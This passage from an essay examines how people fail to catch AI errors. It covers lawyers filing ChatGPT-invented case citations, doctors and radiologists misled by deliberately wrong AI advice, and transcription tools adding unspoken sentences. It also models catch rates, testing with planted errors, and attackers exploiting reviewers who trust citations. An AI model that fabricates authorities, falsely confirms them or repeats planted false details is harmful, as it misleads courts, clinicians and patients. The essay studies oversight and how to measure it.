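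Courts and opponents also got better at finding invented citations. eDiscovery Today doubted this explanation because better detection should have turned up many older cases too. But the database contains only what a court has written about, and courts seldom reopen a finished case to check its citations, which weakens this objection.

If the fall during 2026 is real, sanctions might explain part of it, but Charlotin largely attributes it to better models and tools. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could help separate the two explanations. Both groups have better models, but only lawyers have a licence to lose, so if sanctions deter them, their cases should fall faster. The quarterly totals combine the two groups, so they don't allow this comparison.

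Fines may also do little to prevent false citations. Suppose one false citation in ten leads to a decision that reaches the database (an invented figure). About 27% of the lawyers there paid something, typically around $3,000, so the expected cost of leaving a false citation unchecked would be about $80. Many lawyers charge more than that for the time it takes to read one case. Suspension and public embarrassment surely matter more than the money, but they deter only lawyers who think of them in time. It never occurred to Schwartz that the case might be fake, so he never weighed the risk. The Texas partner knew the risk and had a policy in front of her, so she could have learned hardly anything new from a warning.

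Penalties seem better suited to influencing what lawyers do after someone finds the error. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and concluded that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline, while candour, delay and concealment often affect how severe the consequences become. The Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 and told her it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a federal case in Oregon suggests that a frank firm can avoid sanctions altogether.

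### Rules that require checking

Lawyers in American federal courts already had a duty to check their filings. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The duty continues if the lawyer later defends the filing, and Schwartz and LoDuca made things worse by doing so in April. It applies to every signer, so local counsel can't pass it to a colleague.

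The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on generative AI and says that the amount of verification needed depends on the tool and the task. Vaquill notes that the opinion sets no numerical standard. A firm could comply by adopting a policy as good as the one the Texas partner ignored.

UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filings to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This covers invented cases, and might also cover misdescribed ones if a court reads "accurately cited" to include what the case decided. The Fifth Circuit considered but did not adopt a certification rule for AI, while the Ninth Circuit imposed two years of certification on the firm whose lawyers it suspended.

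*Mata* gives some reason to doubt that requiring another signature will help, since LoDuca signed two false documents under penalty of perjury. A requirement to hand over evidence is harder to satisfy by habit. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal that lawyers and self-represented people attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. Copies don't prove that a case is real, since Schwartz answered a similar order with text from ChatGPT, but the court could compare that text with real records. The newsletter also mentions a proposal to make courts report AI-related sanctions centrally, which would improve the count of detected cases but still miss undetected ones.

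### When the court relies on the false case

Judges are supposed to be the last check on lawyers' citations, but they have missed invented ones too. In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a divorce order in *Shahid v. Esaam* because the trial judge had relied on cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. The judge's signature gave it legal force, which made the invented citations far more dangerous than they would have been in a brief.

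Court staff can also introduce errors. In October 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, explained faulty rulings in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley. An intern had used ChatGPT in one court, and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. That review might well have caught the errors, but nothing prevented a ruling from being published without it. The Mississippi judge afterwards required a second clerk to review drafts and had staff attach printed copies of the cited cases.

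In all three cases the losing side raised the problem. The losing side has the best reason to read a ruling closely, but it needs skill and money to do so, and most of the people in Charlotin's American entries had no lawyer.

Judges also rely on evidence that they cannot check against a database of cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes an English assault case in which a police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with the mother to Copilot and asked for a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. Only the mother could have said which words in the statement were hers. The Court of Appeal left the four-year sentence in place, but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

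## Learning from false content in medicine

Judges usually write an opinion when they discover an invented case, but a doctor who copies a false sentence into a patient's notes may never find out that it was false. Medicine has no public list of such mistakes to match Charlotin's, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately give doctors wrong advice. Because the researchers know which advice is wrong, they can count both the errors people caught and those they missed, which isn't possible with court records.

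### Wrong advice about scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice that appeared to come from an AI system. For each scan, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists classed as very experienced had practiced for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

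| Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still chose the wrong category for more than half of the scans that came with wrong advice. The radiologists had advice on every scan, so the experiment can't separate those whom the system misled from those who would have misjudged the same scan alone. Goddard's review showed that the second group can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures to practice, because the researchers only simulated the AI and made it wrong on 12 of 40 scans. That error rate may have made the readers more careful than they would be with a more accurate product.

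AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer experiment with a commercial AI tool, which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers assessed 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with the AI. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

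The AI's false alarms did not do the same damage. In the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, readers cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. Liu and Gao found much the same pattern when language models audited computer code.

The team also tracked the readers' eyes. In the cases with missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI, about 6% fewer than the 0.47 without it, and each fixation was about 4% shorter. These drops are far too small to explain the loss of almost half the detected cancers on their own. The readers apparently looked nearly as hard with the AI but judged what they saw differently. All of them read without the AI first, but practice would more likely have raised their sensitivity in the second round than lowered it.

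Extensive experience can sometimes protect people completely from AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in only seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. However, those 30 readings came from very few people, and the study tested false alarms, which may be the easier kind of error to resist.

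### Doctors who consult language models

Radiologists in these studies saw a category or a mark on a scan, whereas a language model gives reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

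The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. But the flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, accuracy on the other three fell by about 29 points, twice the average drop. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably even larger.

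The trial shows that doctors can take such a course and still miss plenty of errors. The training may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison, and untrained doctors might have done worse.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) gives a rare direct estimate of how much an AI's wrong suggestions contribute to doctors' errors. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions only in a randomly chosen share. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it, compared with 38.8% if they couldn't.

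The difference was 17 percentage points, but it could be due to chance, since the data fit anything from a slight protective effect to a fivefold increase in the odds. The assistant did raise the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. However, the doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, which probably made the AI look better. The tool's manufacturer is also listed among the authors' affiliations.

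Citations are supposed to make wrong answers easier to catch. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) with 46 physicians, mostly qualified dermatologists. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the assistant's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

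In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the assistant, but in only eight of the 23 where at least one source seemed to. Giving more weight to answers with a supporting source is roughly what a careful reader should do, because the assistant was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found such a source and on 65.8% of the rest. An attacker who can get a convincing document in front of the assistant would benefit from this habit.

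The sample of 48 is small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Some physicians may have judged the citations supportive because they already found the wrong answer persuasive.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is weak evidence that family doctors resist bad advice, because the doctors' accuracy had little room to fall. This large study, which later appeared in *Nature Medicine*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and wrong AI suggestions barely changed their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* nonetheless describes expertise as a "firewall".

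The same problem affects the study's measure of deference, which counts participants as deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right. A physician with an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would get two images wrong 78% of the time, even without any influence from the AI. Still, the 320 medical students who did the same task deferred more than the physicians, and *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, also found experts less likely to follow wrong advice. Expertise very probably helps, though less than the word "firewall" implies. Among physicians who got explanations from a language model, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came before they had formed their own view.

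### How false content enters the record

The doctors in these experiments knew they were looking at an AI's suggestion, but in a clinic, false text may reach them as an ordinary part of the patient's notes. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied OpenAI's speech-to-text program Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38% were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence or a false claim of authority. Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia, whose speech has longer pauses.

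Whisper has since had successors, and medical products usually have a language model turn the transcript into a note, which can introduce new errors. In a 2025 study led by the note-taking company Tortus, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from AI-written summaries of consultations. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences and classed 44% of those as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

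Even at an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one error if errors occurred at random. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so fewer notes would be affected, but some would be much worse. The study also found that 3.45% of transcript sentences had important content that the summary left out.

If someone then gives the note to another model, that model can repeat the false detail and add to it. In a *Communications Medicine* study, Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, physical sign or disease, and gave them to six language models. Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of responses repeated or elaborated on the fabricated detail. Instructing the models to use only clinically validated information cut the average from 66% to 44%. The researchers planted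 these details to imitate an attack, but a transcription error could have the same effect. A doctor who didn't know where an invented test had come from would then see the second model's confident discussion of it as independent confirmation.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tracked AI advice through the records of 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinicians there could press a button to get comments from ChatGPT-4o on their notes. Doctors later reviewed 1,469 of these encounters and found hallucinations in 50 responses (3.4%). The model interpreted "FGC", the clinicians' abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It reported no signs of dehydration in a patient whose note didn't mention hydration. It also flagged an oxygen level as abnormal, although that level is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

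Harmful advice was more common than hallucination. The reviewers found it in 115 responses (7.8%), at least 65 of which contained no hallucination, so software that checked only for invented facts would have missed most of the harmful responses. In 67 of the 115 encounters, the clinician included some or all of the harmful advice in the final notes. The catch rate was therefore 42%, measured in ordinary work with real patients rather than in a test. The reviewers had to infer from the records what the clinicians had adopted. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm.

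Reviewers also had safety concerns about 547 (37%) of the clinicians' own first notes, and the AI's advice reduced the risk in 118 encounters. By this count the tool helped more often than it hurt, though the count doesn't measure how much a corrected allergy drug matters compared with a missed diagnosis. A usability team would keep the tool. A security team probably would too, with a check on recommended medicines, which accounted for the largest share of the harmful advice.

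Underreliance on AI can be as visible in clinics as overreliance. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial, experts reviewed 1,000 AI outputs that accompanied red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 encounters and ignored it in 232. Some of the ignored advice was probably bad, but experts judged only 42 of the 1,000 outputs unsafe or inappropriate to any degree.

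*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors copied from AI. In this trial, some patients talked to a chatbot before they saw a specialist, and the researchers trained a program to tell those patients' medical notes from others. The program did little better than guessing. This counts against wholesale copying, but the program looked for differences across the notes as a group, so it would almost certainly not have detected one copied false statement in every hundred notes.

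### Patients who use AI without a doctor

About one in three people use AI for health advice, according to a poll by the health research organization KFF, cited by DHInsights. Bean and colleagues tested whether AI helps people with such questions in a randomized study of 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read one of ten medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

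The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. This was partly because users left out symptoms the model needed. They also failed to use correct suggestions it had made, which is underreliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) points out that the gap can come from the interaction rather than the model's own errors. The models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions.

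Overreliance is clearer in the other half of Xu's study, in which 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of each person's 12 images. With explanations from a language model, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. A prediction with no explanation led to a smaller rise (8.6 points) and a smaller fall (14.6 points).

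If these gains and losses per image stayed the same, people would be better off with the AI only if it was right more than 21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61%, of the time. The AI in the study was right 83% of the time, so explanations from the language model produced the best average result of any method tested, even though they produced the worst result on the images the AI got wrong. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's reasoning that a clinician checks an explanation against a diagnosis she already has in mind, while a layperson uses it to form an opinion.

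Doctors in Washington state described the best-documented case of physical harm in 2025. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, spent three weeks there and recovered.

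His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what ChatGPT told him. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide but gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. The man may therefore have acted on a statement that was true in another context, much as a lawyer can cite a real case for a claim it doesn't support.

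### Why checking is harder than in law

A lawyer who doubts a citation can search for it, and failing to find the case is a strong warning. Doctors can also look up some claims, such as the maximum dose of a drug. But no register records whether a patient mentioned chest pain on Tuesday, or whether a faint shadow is cancer. In Chen's experiment, the researchers had three years of follow-up confirming that one mammogram was normal, but the radiologist had to decide on the day.

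The original source may also be gone. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians used Nabla's Whisper-based note-taking tool and that the company deleted the audio of consultations for "data safety reasons". Deletion protects patients' privacy, but it means the transcript can be checked only against the doctor's and patient's memories. To check the model's output that the Kenyan patient was not dehydrated, someone would have had to repeat the examination.

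A court can settle whether a quotation appears in an opinion, but medical experts can disagree about whether an AI's output fits its source, even when the source is still available. Xu's team asked three dermatologists to rate whether the AI's explanations fitted the skin photographs, and agreement among them was only fair to moderate.

Time is the most obvious constraint. Chen's readers spent a median of 25 to 34 seconds on each case, depending on how many marks the AI displayed. The Pakistani doctors had about 12 minutes per case, but the cases were hypothetical, with no patients to interrupt them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, so they may be least likely to check for the errors that most need checking.

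A lawyer's opponent benefits from finding a false citation, but nobody in a consulting room has a comparable interest in finding a false statement. A pharmacist may catch a wrong dose and a blood test may overturn a diagnosis, but both checks usually start from what the doctor has written.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians can learn from patient outcomes that an AI is wrong. Physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. In fact, all the patients were equally sensitive. The physicians saw the result of each treatment but still struggled to learn that the labels were wrong, even though this feedback was faster and much clearer than feedback in real practice.

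People given a way to check an AI's output may not use it. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians who unconditionally trusted a cancer tool's predictions, including some that the developers knew were incorrect. The doctors who had helped build the tool liked its gallery of similar past patients, but other users ignored it. This is an anecdote from the developers, without numbers, but it matches what happened to the citation policy at Sullivan & Cromwell.

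### What the regulators say

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses automation bias in its guidance on software that advises clinicians. Such software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't have to rely mainly on them. In the 2022 version, the FDA warned that the bias is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and when the decision is urgent.

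In January 2026 the FDA said it no longer intends to enforce its device rules on software that gives just one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The requirement that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation looks like a weaker safeguard after Chanda's experiment. Its physicians had the sources in front of them and had to assess each one, yet most of those who found support for a wrong answer gave up a right one. Tools that only draft notes usually count as administrative software in the United States, so they don't have to meet even this requirement.

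The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors and to consider the training and working conditions of the people who will use a device, but it doesn't mention automation bias. The AI Act does, and it will apply to many medical devices alongside the Regulation. However, the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The most useful official statement came in 2021, before most of these tools existed, when the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and Britain published ten principles for medical devices that use machine learning. Under one of them, developers should focus on how the human and the AI perform together, rather than on the model in isolation. A manufacturer that followed it would have to report how often doctors catch the device's mistakes, but none of the three regulators set a minimum acceptable rate.

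## Measuring how often wrong outputs get through

Without a minimum catch rate from the regulators, each organization has to measure its own and decide whether it is good enough. Multiplying the earlier formula by the number of outputs turns it into a count:

wrong outputs acted on = number of outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate).

Suppose the AI assistant in the law firm example supplies 2,000 citations a year, and 3% of them, or 60, refer to cases that don't exist. If the firm's lawyers catch 90% of these fakes, six end up in court. The firm then switches to a better model, which invents only 1% of its citations, or 20 a year. But the lawyers now see so few fakes that they check less carefully and catch only 60%, so eight end up in court. The better model reduces the number of fakes that reach court only if the lawyers catch more than 70% of them, because missing 30% of 20 would again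 let six through.

The chance of a planted citation getting past the firm's lawyers has risen from 10% with the old model to 40% with the new one. But the lawyers now catch only 12 fake citations a year, down from 54, so a manager who sees only the caught errors would think the problem had nearly gone away.

The firm also needs a separate calculation for each kind of error, because lawyers who catch 90% of invented cases might catch hardly any misdescribed ones.

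### Whether people miss rare errors more often

The fall from 90% to 60% is invented, but psychologists have found similar falls in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in a suitcase X-ray. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

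Professionals miss rare targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners. These are the worst figures, not typical ones, and they don't by themselves show that rarity caused the misses.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change, but their willingness to report a target fell by about 1.8 standard deviations. This is a very large effect, but publication bias may have inflated it, since smaller studies tended to report bigger falls. People may also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to evidence described in *Using Eye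 Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

If this carries over to citations, a lawyer who misses a fake could probably have recognized it, so more training in what fakes look like would not help much.

The effect was stronger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. A lawyer who looks up citations gets similar feedback, because nearly every search confirms that the case exists. She doesn't get that feedback when judging whether a case supports a claim, so rarity may matter less for that task.

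*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with a simulated AI. Participants decided whether a picture contained a T among similar L-shaped figures, and the AI drew a box around the T it had supposedly found. In one experiment with 208 participants, the AI was right on 50% to 95% of pictures, depending on the group. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 87% with the least accurate AI to 97% with the most accurate.

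Sometimes the AI drew a box around an L in a picture without a T. This error is easy to spot, because people only have to look inside the box. They nearly always noticed it when the AI was right half the time, but noticed it significantly less often when the AI was right 95% of the time. However, each person in the 95% group saw only two errors of this kind.

Later experiments by the same team, with less carefully selected participants, gave mixed results. In one, people noticed 78% of wrong boxes when the AI was 70% accurate and 64% when it was 90% accurate, but the trend could have been due to chance. In another, people noticed the fewest wrong boxes with the least accurate AI. The direct evidence from AI experiments is therefore much weaker than the evidence from visual search. A firm that changes models should measure its catch rate again rather than assume it has fallen.

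The catch rate can fall without people becoming complacent. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the harm from a missed error. As errors become rarer, this worker sensibly checks less, and the share of all outputs that are wrong and get through stays the same until checking is no longer worthwhile. In the law firm, the catch rate would fall to 70%, and six fakes a year would still reach court. By this standard, lawyers who catch only 60% have relaxed more than the AI's improvement justifies. The exact result depends on how quickly the chance of finding an error rises with checking time, and Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, not on people.

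### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The firm can't work out its catch rate from ordinary work, because it doesn't know how many errors it has missed. It can estimate the rate by planting known errors under safe conditions and counting how many the reviewers report. If they find 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. At that rate, about 12 of the old model's 60 fakes a year would get through, though the number could plausibly be from 7 to 20.

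The interval also includes 70%, so this test couldn't show whether the firm gained from its better model. The firm would have to plant roughly 250 errors to narrow the margin of error to about five percentage points either way.

Planting that many fake citations would make them much more common than usual. If people catch more errors when errors are common, the test would overstate how many they normally catch. With the new model, only 1% of citations are fake, and planting even 50 in a year would raise the share to about 3.4%. Spreading the 50 over two years would keep the share to about 2.2%, but the firm would wait twice as long for the result.

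The planted errors should also be far apart. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that people using AI coding agents caught hidden defects more often right after the agent had visibly failed, and that this advantage shrank after one correct interaction. If one brief contained several planted errors, catching one would alert the reviewer to the rest.

In two studies that planted errors in AI outputs, reviewers caught fewer than half of them. Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors in a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44%.

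The result depends heavily on which errors the tester chooses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so human reviewers may not share this weakness. But a firm that plants only invented cases will not learn whether its reviewers catch missing exceptions or misdescribed rulings.

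Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. The firm could check for this by asking an independent lawyer to audit a random sample of the briefs it has filed. But an audit alone is a slow way to measure something rare. If the lawyer found no fakes among 300 citations, the firm could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of its filed citations were fake. In the example, the true figure is 0.3% or 0.4%.

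### Removing the errors and telling the reviewers

If a planted false citation reached a judge, the lawyer who signed the brief would have to explain it. The firm should therefore record the exact location and original text of every planted error before a reviewer sees the draft. Someone other than the reviewer should keep this list. Nobody should be able to file the brief until that person has restored the original text and searched the final version for every planted name and reference.

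Restoring the original text matters even when the reviewer catches the error, because the reviewer may have fixed it badly, as the lawyers in *Couvrette* did. The firm must also keep test drafts out of the files its assistant searches, or the assistant could later retrieve a planted case and cite the firm's own document as the source.

Planting errors in live work is sometimes too dangerous. An associate's email to a client can leave the firm in seconds, and a false allergy in a patient's notes could kill someone before the tester removed it. In these cases the organization should test on copies of old work, although reviewers will probably realize that nothing is at stake.

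Reviewers who know about a test behave differently. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me*, after learning of a failed task, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked the next round more thoroughly. A firm that keeps its test secret will get a figure closer to normal behaviour the first time, but the lawyers will learn of the test as soon as someone reports a planted error. They may also resent the deception and start to hide their mistakes.

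It seems better to tell the lawyers that planted errors will appear from time to time, without saying when, and to report results by review step rather than by person. The lawyers may then check more carefully than before, which is welcome, but the measured catch rate will hold only while the programme continues.

The extra care may make little difference. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planted errors are more dependable for measuring a review than for improving it.

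### Counting the right answers that people reject

A reviewer could reach a 100% catch rate by rejecting everything, so the test also has to record how often reviewers question correct outputs. The experts in *EduPanel* questioned 10% of the AI's correct ratings. If the firm's lawyers had the same false-alarm rate, they would wrongly question 194 of the 1,940 genuine citations from the old model while catching 54 fakes, so about one query in five would be justified. With the new model, they would wrongly question 198 genuine citations and catch 12 fakes, so about one query in 18 would be justified. This may help explain why people become reluctant to question outputs when errors are rare.

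Ibrahim and colleagues review several measures of reliance. The simplest, agreement, is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's, whether or not the AI influenced it. The switch fraction counts only how often people change an earlier answer to match the AI's. For numerical answers, the weight of advice is how far a person moves towards the AI's answer, divided by the distance between their first answer and the AI's. If an associate values a claim at $100,000, then raises her estimate to $150,000 after seeing the AI's estimate of $200,000, the weight is 0.5.

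None of these shows whether people were right to move towards the AI's answer. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers look separately at how often people follow right advice and how often they resist wrong advice. Combining the two into one score could conceal a fall in resistance if useful agreement rose at the same time. In the experiment where physicians saw an AI's sources, they kept a right answer despite wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases (65%).

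Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these measures work much better for an AI that gives one answer than for a language model that gives several paragraphs over a long conversation, where a user may accept one sentence and reject the next. They suggest measuring how much of the AI's text survives in the final version. This works for general influence but is a poor guide to security, because an associate could rewrite every sentence of a memo and keep its one invented case. Counting citations makes more sense for the law firm, because a reviewer can accept or reject each one.

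People can make avoidable errors by rejecting good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect lies with advice from an accurate model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.90 alone, but people who had its advice scored 0.76, losing about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people rely more on automation when it is more reliable, but by less than its reliability warrants, so underreliance may grow as AI improves.

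### How much checking is worth paying for

Checking pays when

cost of a check < error rate × catch rate × loss from an error that gets through.

The right-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose a lawyer who costs the firm $200 an hour takes five minutes to check a citation, so each check costs about $17, and a fake citation that reaches court costs the firm $5,000. With a 1% error rate and a 90% catch rate, each check prevents an average loss of $45, well above its cost. With a 0.1% error rate, it prevents only $4.50, so checking costs nearly four times what it saves.

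A check that misses most errors may cost more than it saves, even when errors are fairly common. At a 1% error rate and a 30% catch rate, the check prevents $15 in losses, which is less than it costs.

The loss from a fake varies by citation. At a 0.1% error rate, the $17 check is worth making if a fake would cost more than about $18,900, which is plausible for a case that the whole argument depends on. The firm could check those cases and skip those cited only for background.

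The rule works less well for attacks, because the error rate then becomes the chance that somebody has planted a false output. Nobody knows that chance, and it could rise once attackers learn that the firm has stopped checking.

The firm also needs evidence that the error rate is low. In the example, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about 0.38%. Using the method that Lijo applies to this problem, the firm would need to check about 790 citations in a row without finding a fake to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. If it found one, it would need to check many more. The result would apply only to that model and that kind of work.

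When the firm isn't sure how reliable the AI is, it should err towards checking. In Lijo's main example, an error that gets through loses the firm ten hours, and a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find one. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of working time per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once the time lost to extra errors is counted. A worker who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about seven minutes.

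Employees who ignore a rule to check everything may have done a similar calculation. *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, a 2009 paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, argued that people who reject security advice are often rational. The advice protects them from rare losses but takes effort every day, and the experts who write it don't count that effort. Herley estimated that if people spent even a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing (fraudulent messages that steal passwords), their time would cost about a hundred times more than all phishing losses.

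Herley's argument applies well to the firm's lower error rate. Checking all 2,000 citations costs about $34,000 a year, and prevents $90,000 in losses at a 1% error rate but only $9,000 at 0.1%. At the lower rate, lawyers who ignored the checking rule would save the firm about $25,000 a year, but they might also learn to ignore rules that matter.

The argument is much weaker when someone else bears the loss. An associate who skips a check saves five minutes of her own time, while the client may lose the case. Her choice can be rational for her but bad for the firm and the client together, so the firm should count the whole loss, including the client's.

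### How often people check in practice

Records of real use show how often people visibly question an AI, but not how many errors they catch. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. Users replied to an answer containing a checkable claim or recommendation in 368,644 cases, and in 28.7% of these replies they asked for support for the answer or disputed it.

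The records don't show whether people checked other answers outside the chat. The study also leaves out any answer that ended a conversation, although that may be the answer the user acted on. It would have counted Schwartz as checking when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, even though asking the chatbot didn't verify the case. A language model classified the replies, and one person reviewed a sample of those it had labelled as questioning, so nobody knows how many questioning replies it missed.

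Users questioned answers much more often in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Most answers gave people little to check. Only 1.33% included a written web address, while 31.9% appeared to appeal to research, experts or another authority.

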